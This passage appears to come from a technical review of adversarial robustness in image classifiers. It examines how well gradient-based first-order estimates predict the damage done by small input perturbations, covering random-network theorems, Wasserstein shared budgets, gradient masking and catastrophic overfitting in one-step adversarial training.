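Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradient norms were much larger on test images than on training images. After about 50 passes through the enlarged CIFAR-10 data, the average ℓ1 norm on the training images kept falling and no longer depended on d, even without adversarial training. On the test images, the norm rose as training continued and scaled like √d. A first-order estimate computed on training data is therefore too low for new data, and the shortfall grows with image size.

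They suggest that, away from the training points, networks return to the large gradients they had at initialisation. But the residual r may account for part of the gap. The cross-entropy gradient contains r as a factor, and r is smaller on examples the network has fitted, so the loss gradient would be smaller on training images even if the scores were equally steep on both sets.

The gradient of squared error also contains the residual, so it should show the same kind of gap. It is less certain that the gap would widen during training. In the experiment, the cross-entropy on test images began to rise after 40 to 50 passes even though the error rate kept falling, which can happen when a network becomes more confident in its mistakes. Such confidence flattens the softmax, which can reduce the gradient of squared error.

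*Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) reports a related difference between Euclidean gradient norms on training and test data. The norm on test data tracked the gap between training and test performance in every setting, but the norm on training data did not predict that gap well for two of the three network designs. To estimate the risk increase, one should therefore measure both the residual and the gradient on held-out data.

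### Random networks, where one step is enough

A large gradient at x has little effect if it shrinks a short distance away, but in random networks the gradient stays almost constant over the distance needed to change the output. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proved that following the gradient in such a network over a short Euclidean distance flips the sign of the output if each layer is much narrower than the one before.

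*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) showed that one gradient step is enough to flip the sign of the output in random networks with one hidden layer, including very wide ones. The inputs have Euclidean length √d, so a typical coordinate has size 1. With high probability, the output and the Euclidean norm of its gradient both have constant size, whatever d is. For smooth activation functions, the curvature in any direction is at most about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The gradient therefore changes little until the input has moved a distance comparable to √d, but moving the input a constant distance along the gradient is enough to flip the output's sign.

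ReLU networks have no such curvature bound, so the proof counts how many ReLUs switch on or off. With 3,072 coordinates, a fixed input change of Euclidean length 1 switches each ReLU with a probability of at most about 7%. Many ReLUs may switch in a wide network, but most of the gradient is unaffected. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* found that an image and its attacked version can lie in different linear regions of a trained network, but the linear estimate can still hold when they do.

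In experiments with one hidden layer, a single step flipped the sign for every input tested once d and the width both exceeded about 50. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way, but the deeper ones had to be larger.

The theorem limits Euclidean distance, but its proof also implies a result for the ℓ∞ box. Apart from its component along x, the gradient is a Gaussian vector, so its slopes are similar in size and its ℓ1 norm is about 0.8√d times its Euclidean norm. For a ReLU network, the sign step can therefore move a typical output to zero with ε ≈ 1.25/√d, or about 0.023 for d = 3,072. This step has a Euclidean length of about 1.25, well within the range where the gradient is nearly constant.

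A score change of this order has a large effect on squared error. Suppose a sigmoid turns the score into a probability and the label is 1. Moving the score from 1 to −1 lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.27 and raises the squared error from 0.07 to 0.53. As d grows, the radius needed for this change shrinks like 1/√d, but the rise in squared error stays the same.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) extends the single-step result to random convolutional networks. For an input whose coordinates are at most 1 in absolute value, one gradient step of constant Euclidean length flips the sign of the output with probability at least 0.95. The proof requires a fixed number of layers, limits on how much the layers widen, a large enough image and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU.

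This result too is for Euclidean distance. The ℓ∞ version follows from two bounds in the proof: the gradient's Euclidean norm is at least a constant, and its largest coordinate is at most about √(log d/d) when the layers are of comparable size. By Hölder's inequality, ‖g‖₂² ≤ ‖g‖₁‖g‖∞, so

‖g‖₁ ≥ ‖g‖₂²/‖g‖∞,

which is at least of order √(d/log d). The √d growth therefore holds for these networks up to a logarithmic factor, and the slopes are not concentrated in a few coordinates. The same bounds show that the gradient step changes no coordinate by more than a constant times √(log d/d), so it fits inside an ℓ∞ box whose radius shrinks to zero as d grows.

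The constants are far too large for the theorem to guarantee anything about real images. With five convolutional layers and a shifted softplus activation, the step in the proof can be tens of millions of units long, but a 224-by-224-pixel colour image with values between 0 and 1 has a Euclidean length of at most 388. The theorem shows how the required change scales with d, but the evidence that small steps work at practical sizes comes from experiments.

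Random networks classify no better than chance, so these theorems matter in practice only if training preserves the property they prove. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, proved that it does for wide networks with one hidden layer whose weights stay close to their starting values. For inputs of Euclidean length 1, a single gradient step of length about 1/√d flips the prediction. The result holds for all weights close enough to their starting values, so it covers training with squared error as well as cross-entropy. With Gaussian starting weights, every such network has an error rate of at least 90% under attack, even if it classifies unchanged inputs well.

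Dohmatob and Bietti (2022) also found, in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, that badly scaled random starting weights can make networks in this regime less robust. In the experiments by Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, accuracy under attack improved as the weights were allowed to move further from their starting values.

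## How well the estimate predicts damage in trained networks

Three studies tested how well gradients predict the damage that attacks do to trained networks. All three measured cross-entropy or accuracy, so their results apply only partly to squared error.

### Gradient norms and label changes at a small radius

The first test used the small CIFAR-10 networks that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had trained with cross-entropy to compare gradient penalties with adversarial training. Each had six convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. The set also included networks trained on seven-step attacks and networks with a penalty on differences between the gradients of the raw scores. The researchers used each method at several strengths. They then attacked every network with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and returns the input to the box of allowed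 inputs if a step leaves it. The box had a radius of 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255.

Vulnerability here means the share of images whose predicted label the attack changed. When plotted against the average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient, it followed almost the same curve for every training method. Several other attacks were also tested on ten networks trained with the ℓ1 penalty. The share of changed labels differed considerably between attacks, but for each attack it rose almost linearly with the gradient norm.

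The gradient norm therefore ranks these networks well. The experiment does not show whether the estimate gives the right size of increase, because ε‖g‖₁ predicts a rise in loss, not a number of label changes. A closer test in the same study used CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 256 pixels a side. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues divided the average rise in cross-entropy by ε and compared the result with the average gradient norm at the original images. The two rose and fell together throughout training, but the gradient norm was about half as large. The first-order estimate was thus about half the measured rise, even though the attack moved each pixel value by only a fifth of one 8-bit level.

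An estimate that is half the true rise in cross-entropy can be further off for squared error, or can err in the other direction. Suppose the output is a sigmoid of a linear score, the label is 1, and the adversary can lower the score by 1.5:

| Probability of the true label | Cross-entropy, predicted rise | Cross-entropy, true rise | Squared error, predicted rise | Squared error, true rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
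| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.027 | 0.101 |
| 0.2 | 1.20 | 1.33 | 0.384 | 0.257 |

For the correctly classified input, the estimate is half the true rise in cross-entropy and about a quarter of the true rise in squared error. For the misclassified input, it is slightly too low for cross-entropy and about 50% too high for squared error, which flattens out as it approaches its maximum.

### Linearisation error at the usual radius

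Qin and colleagues measured γ, the largest gap between the loss and its tangent plane, at the much larger radius of 8/255. They trained a Wide-ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 by adversarial training with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 attack steps. During training, they used a 50-step optimiser to search for the largest gap on the training images. The loss was again cross-entropy. They also measured accuracy under a strong attack that tries every wrong label in turn.

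| Attack steps in training | Order of magnitude of γ | Accuracy, unchanged images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

The difference between the two values of γ also matters for squared error. Suppose the cross-entropy at an image is close to zero and its tangent plane is almost flat, so the first-order estimate is close to zero for either γ. If γ is 0.1, no allowed change can lower the true label's probability much below 0.90, so the one-hot squared error stays below about 0.02. If γ is 10 and the loss rises that far above the plane, the probability falls to about 0.00005 and the squared error is at least 0.9999.

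The measured γ is a lower limit on the true one because a search can miss the largest gap. The measurements in the table also come from training images, where gradients tend to be smaller than on new images. But on test images, Qin and colleagues again found much larger gaps after two-step training than after 20-step training.

### Budgets shared across the distribution

Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, tested first-order predictions on many more networks. Their theory covers adversaries with a shared budget, which can choose the largest coordinate change t separately for each input as long as (E t^p)^{1/p} ≤ ε for some fixed p above 1. If the loss is Lipschitz in the input, the worst-case expected loss rises by

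ε (E‖g‖₁^q)^{1/q}, with 1/p + 1/q = 1,

plus a remainder that shrinks faster than ε. For adversaries limited in another norm, the dual norm ‖g‖_* replaces ‖g‖₁.

The formula comes from using Hölder's inequality twice. Across coordinates, it limits the first-order rise at each input to t‖g‖₁. Across the distribution, it gives

E[t‖g‖₁] ≤ (E t^p)^{1/p} (E‖g‖₁^q)^{1/q} ≤ ε (E‖g‖₁^q)^{1/q}.

The adversary reaches this limit by making t proportional to ‖g‖₁^{q−1}, which equals ‖g‖₁ when p = 2. In the earlier example, where ‖g‖₁ was 0.2 for half the inputs and 5 for the rest, the adversary's best choice is to move each input in the first half by 0.06ε and each input in the second half by 1.41ε.

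As p tends to infinity, q tends to 1, so the exponent q − 1 tends to zero. Every input then moves by the full ε, and the formula reduces to ε E‖g‖₁, the usual first-order estimate when each input has its own ℓ∞ limit.

The formula can fail at p = 1 because the adversary can then concentrate all of the allowed change on a few inputs, moving them so far that the gradients at the original inputs no longer determine the rise in expected squared error.

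The theorem also covers squared error when the classifier outputs probabilities and is Lipschitz. Extending it from loss to accuracy requires a stronger assumption.

### From a rise in loss to a fall in accuracy

Let A be the accuracy on unchanged inputs and A_ε the accuracy under attack. Let C be the average loss on correctly classified inputs and W the average loss on misclassified ones, both before the attack. If an input that the attack flips ends up with a typical misclassified loss, each flip raises the total loss by about W − C. A limited rise in loss then allows only a limited number of flips:

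A − A_ε ≤ (rise in expected loss)/(W − C).

Dividing by A gives the lower bound that Bai and colleagues use for relative accuracy:

A_ε/A ≥ 1 − (rise in expected loss)/(A(W − C)).

Replacing the rise by its first-order estimate gives a prediction that requires no search for the worst attack.

The proof assumes separation, meaning that under any allowed attack, the distributions of correctly classified and misclassified inputs each move by a distance that shrinks faster than ε. Bai and colleagues interpret this to mean that the classes are so well separated that small attacks rarely succeed. Taken literally, the assumption is too strong for ordinary classifiers, because shifting every image by ε in the same direction moves the distribution of correctly classified images by about ε, even if no label changes.

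The bound can also fail badly at a fixed radius, because an attack only needs to push an input just past the decision boundary, where its loss may be far below W. Suppose a two-label classifier gives the true label a probability of 0.6 on 90% of inputs and 0.01 on the other 10%. An adversary that can lower the true label's score by slightly more than 0.405 can reduce the 0.6 to just below 0.5, so accuracy falls from 90% to zero. The average cross-entropy rises by only 0.204, while W − C is 4.09, so the formula allows a fall of 5 percentage points, or 10 if squared error is used instead.

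By contrast, the bound of 4R_ε on the error rate for a single output needs no separation assumption. In this example R_ε is about 0.32, so the bound is about 1.28. It still holds, but it gives no information because an error rate can't exceed 1.

### First-order bounds on 60 networks

Bai and colleagues compared their bounds with attack results on 60 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. For separate ℓ∞ limits, they computed the rise in cross-entropy with the gradient formula and also measured it after a single sign step. They used the lower of the two resulting accuracies as the bound. They took the reference accuracy from 50-step PGD attacks at 2/255 and 4/255 and from AutoAttack at 8/255.

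At the two smaller radii, the lower bounds stayed below the measured relative accuracy. The gap was about 1 to 3.5 percentage points for most networks at 2/255, and about 1 to 6 points at 4/255. The 60 networks included two that Pang and colleagues had trained with squared error, and the bounds worked about as well for them:

| Network trained with squared error | Radius | Measured relative accuracy | First-order lower bound |
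|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10 | 2/255 | 94.5% | 92.5% |
| Pang and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10 | 4/255 | 87.1% | 83.8% |
| Pang and colleagues, WideResNet-70-16 | 2/255 | 95.2% | 93.0% |
| Pang and colleagues, WideResNet-70-16 | 4/255 | 88.3% | 85.0% |

At 8/255, some of the lower bounds on accuracy were higher than the measured accuracy. Accuracy measured under an attack can't be lower than the worst-case accuracy, so these bounds were wrong. Bai and colleagues explain that the loss of most of the networks is no longer nearly linear at 8/255, which makes the first-order estimate too low.

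This is compatible with Qin and colleagues' small values of γ, because a small error in the loss can cause a much larger error in the predicted accuracy. For example, if A = 0.87 and W − C = 1.5, underestimating the average cross-entropy by 0.1 raises the bound on relative accuracy by 0.1/(0.87 × 1.5), or nearly 8 percentage points.

The main advantage of the bounds is speed. For 100 images on a WideResNet-70-16, computing both the lower bound and the one-step attack's upper bound took 1.46 seconds, while AutoAttack took 2,369 seconds.

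The bounds were looser for shared budgets. With a root-mean-square budget of 1/255, they were about 2 to 20 points below the measured relative accuracy, depending on the network. Some of this gap may come from weak attacks. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that searches for nearby misclassified inputs and then divides the budget among them. On a ResNet-18 with a root-mean-square budget of 8/255, it reduced accuracy to 25.19%, compared with 46.71% for the attack Bai and colleagues had used.

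### Training with a shared budget

Bai, He and colleagues (2025) turned the theory into a training method in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* by replacing the adversary in TRADES with one that has a root-mean-square budget of 8/255. The ideal allocation of this budget depends on gradient norms across the whole training set, and these change with every weight update. They therefore estimated the overall gradient norm from a random 10% of the training images and gave each batch a budget proportional to its own gradient norm.

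Five networks from RobustBench that were already robust were trained with the method for at most 20 more passes through CIFAR-10. Accuracy under shared-budget attacks rose in all five, by 1.15 to 9.66 percentage points. Under attacks with a separate limit on each image, accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points in the two networks originally trained only on CIFAR-10, but fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points in the three that had used extra data. Accuracy on unchanged images fell by 1 to 3.6 points in all five.

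The first-order theory thus gives a useful rule for distributing a training budget, but the experiment does not test how accurately the formula predicts damage. The measured gains also depend on a type of 20-step attack that Le and colleagues later improved, so the true accuracy under a shared budget may be considerably lower.

### Why damage to loss and damage to accuracy diverge

Accuracy depends only on which label has the highest score, while cross-entropy and squared error depend on the probabilities. Doubling all the raw scores, for example, changes both losses but none of the predicted labels. Le and colleagues prove that for a loss to always rank classifiers by worst-case risk in the same order as the error rate does, it must be a positive multiple of the error rate plus a constant that may depend on the label.

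They also prove that the disagreement can be almost total. For cross-entropy and several other losses, and for any positive radius, there are data and two classifiers such that the classifier with the lower worst-case loss makes errors almost everywhere under attack, while the other makes none. The theorem applies to any loss function whose lowest value for a correct prediction is below its lowest value for a wrong one, provided that some correct predictions have losses at least as high as the lowest loss for a wrong prediction, or arbitrarily close to it.

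Squared error meets this condition. Suppose there are ten labels and the outputs stay constant inside each box. A classifier that gives the true label a probability of 0.11 and every other label slightly under 0.10 is always right, but its one-hot squared error is 0.88. That is higher than the 0.52 of a classifier that is always wrong because it gives the true label 0.49 and one wrong label 0.51.

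Cross-entropy and the error rate can also differ as measures of damage in trained networks. Le and colleagues found pairs of CIFAR-10 networks in which one network had the higher estimated worst-case risk under cross-entropy and the other had the higher estimated risk under the error rate. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the same rise in cross-entropy corresponded to a different loss of accuracy at the end of training than at the earlier stage where cross-entropy on test images was lowest.

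The choice of loss also affects how well an attack works. In the experiments of Bai and colleagues, networks kept an average accuracy of 57.66% under AutoAttack with a separate ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 for each image. A shared budget of the same size allows all of those attacks and more, yet a shared-budget attack on cross-entropy left accuracy higher, at 61.32%. Misclassified images have large cross-entropy gradients, so the attack used much of its budget on images that were already misclassified. With a loss that is constant on misclassified images, the attack reduced accuracy to 45.46%.

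An attack on squared error would waste some of its budget too. For a sigmoid output, squared error rises fastest with the score when the true label has a probability of 1/3, and such an input is already misclassified. The attack would waste less on confident mistakes, where squared error is nearly flat. (If the aim is to measure R_ε and not accuracy, none of this is waste, because raising the error on a misclassified input counts in full.)

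### Gradient masking

A network masks its gradients when a damaging change exists inside the box but the gradient at the input is tiny or points in an unhelpful direction. Saturated outputs can cause this, as in defensive distillation. According to Qin and colleagues, training against weak attacks can also cause it by making the loss surface so jagged that a few gradient steps do not find the damaging changes.

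Gradient masking is hard to detect because it makes both the first-order estimate and the damage found by a gradient-based attack too low. The two numbers can agree closely while the true risk increase is much larger. Their agreement is therefore convincing only if the attack could also have succeeded where the local gradient is misleading. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues cite Athalye and colleagues (2018), who broke masked-gradient defences by reconstructing approximate gradients.

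Qin and colleagues suggest that ordinary adversarial training may leave some masking. They compared an adversarially trained Wide-ResNet-40-8 with one trained to have a low γ. If the loss is nearly linear, a weak attack should do almost as much damage as a strong one. The adversarially trained network was slightly more accurate under a weak attack at 8/255 (57.94% against 56.44%) but less accurate under the strongest attack (49.79% against 52.81%).

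### The sudden collapse of one-step adversarial training

One-step adversarial training can produce severe masking without warning, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. One-step training is attractive because running a multi-step attack on every batch takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports a run in which accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single pass through the data. The network still withstood the one-step attack used in training, so the failure did not appear in the training records.

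A simple case shows how both can be true. Suppose the label is 0. Along the straight line from an image to its one-step attacked version, the output starts at 0.1, rises to 0.9 halfway, and returns to 0.1 at the end. The squared error is then 0.01 after the full step but 0.81 after half the step. Training on the attacked image does not lower the error at the halfway point.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) identifies an early sign of the collapse. Shortly beforehand, the one-step attack lowered the loss on a few training images instead of raising it. For a full sign step, the first-order estimate of the rise is ε‖g‖₁, so γ exceeds that estimate on these images. Penalizing such cases during training prevented the collapse with little extra computation.

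Researchers disagree about the cause. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* attributes the collapse to the weights gradually moving in a direction that does not affect the training objective. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor attack, in which a particular pattern in the input triggers a chosen output, and suggests that the network overfits to the pattern that the one-step attack adds. Both explanations could be correct, since one concerns the weights and the other concerns what the network responds to.

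According to the survey of remedies in *SORA* (2026), Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 that starting the attack from a random point can prevent the collapse. Later methods add more noise or adjust the step size during training. But when *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) combined random starts with a penalty on the squared distance between the outputs before and after the attack step, training with an ordinary sign step still collapsed in one of three runs.

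The same paper links the collapse to gradients concentrated in a few coordinates and replaces the sign step with one derived from another ℓp norm. With such gradients, most of a sign step's movement adds little to the predicted rise but takes the input further from where the gradient was measured. Networks trained with the new step reached 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and training them took 1.42 times as much computation as plain one-step training.

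The list of Bai and colleagues includes two networks from the 2020 research on one-step training. At 8/255, the network from Wong and colleagues kept 43.21% accuracy, and the one from Andriushchenko and Flammarion kept 43.93%. For the second network, the first-order lower bound on relative accuracy was 5 points below the measured value at 4/255. The estimate can therefore remain useful after one-step training if the collapse does not occur.

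### Testing the estimate with squared error

There is little direct evidence on how well the estimate predicts rises in squared error. In *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (Hu, 2021), networks trained with squared error had similar accuracy on new data to those trained with cross-entropy, and were more robust and better calibrated. The paper's theory covers very wide networks that behave nearly like models linear in their weights. These results don't show whether the networks' gradients predict the damage. The results for the two networks from Pang and colleagues are closer to a direct test, but Bai and colleagues computed their bounds from cross-entropy and compared them with accuracy.

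A direct test would plot the predicted rise in expected squared error against the rise found by attacks, at radii from about 0.1/255 to 16/255. It should use held-out images and networks trained in several ways, with both losses. A collapsed one-step network would be a useful control because a sound test should reveal a large failure in it.

For each image, one gradient computation gives the linearised-loss prediction, 2ε‖Jᵀr‖₁. With ten labels, ten gradient computations give the Jacobian J, from which the experimenter can also calculate the upper limit for linearised outputs.

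The attack should maximise squared error directly, with many steps and random starts. The experimenter should also try changes found by attacking cross-entropy and the raw scores, because the squared-error gradient is almost zero on images the network classifies confidently. For each image, the experimenter keeps the highest squared error found at that radius or any smaller one. The average of these values is only a lower bound on R_ε, so for networks small enough for a verifier, the experimenter should also report a certified upper bound.

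A toy classifier shows what the plot might look like. Its output is a sigmoid of a linear score with weights w, and it assigns the true label a probability of 0.9 on 80% of inputs and 0.2 on the rest. Its expected squared error R is then 0.136, and can rise by at most 0.864.

| Change in score, ε‖w‖₁ | Linearised loss | Linearised output | True risk increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0066 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 |
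| 0.5 | 0.033 | 0.036 | 0.034 |
| 1.5 | 0.098 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| 15 | 0.98 | 3.6 | 0.86 |

Both predictions are accurate for small changes, too low in the middle of the range, and too high once they pass the ceiling. At a change of 6, the linearised output is almost exact on average only because two large errors cancel. It predicts a rise of 0.40 for the confident, correct inputs, where the true rise is 0.95, and 2.46 for the misclassified ones, where the true rise is 0.36. The test should therefore report separate results for inputs with small, medium and large residuals, as well as the overall average.
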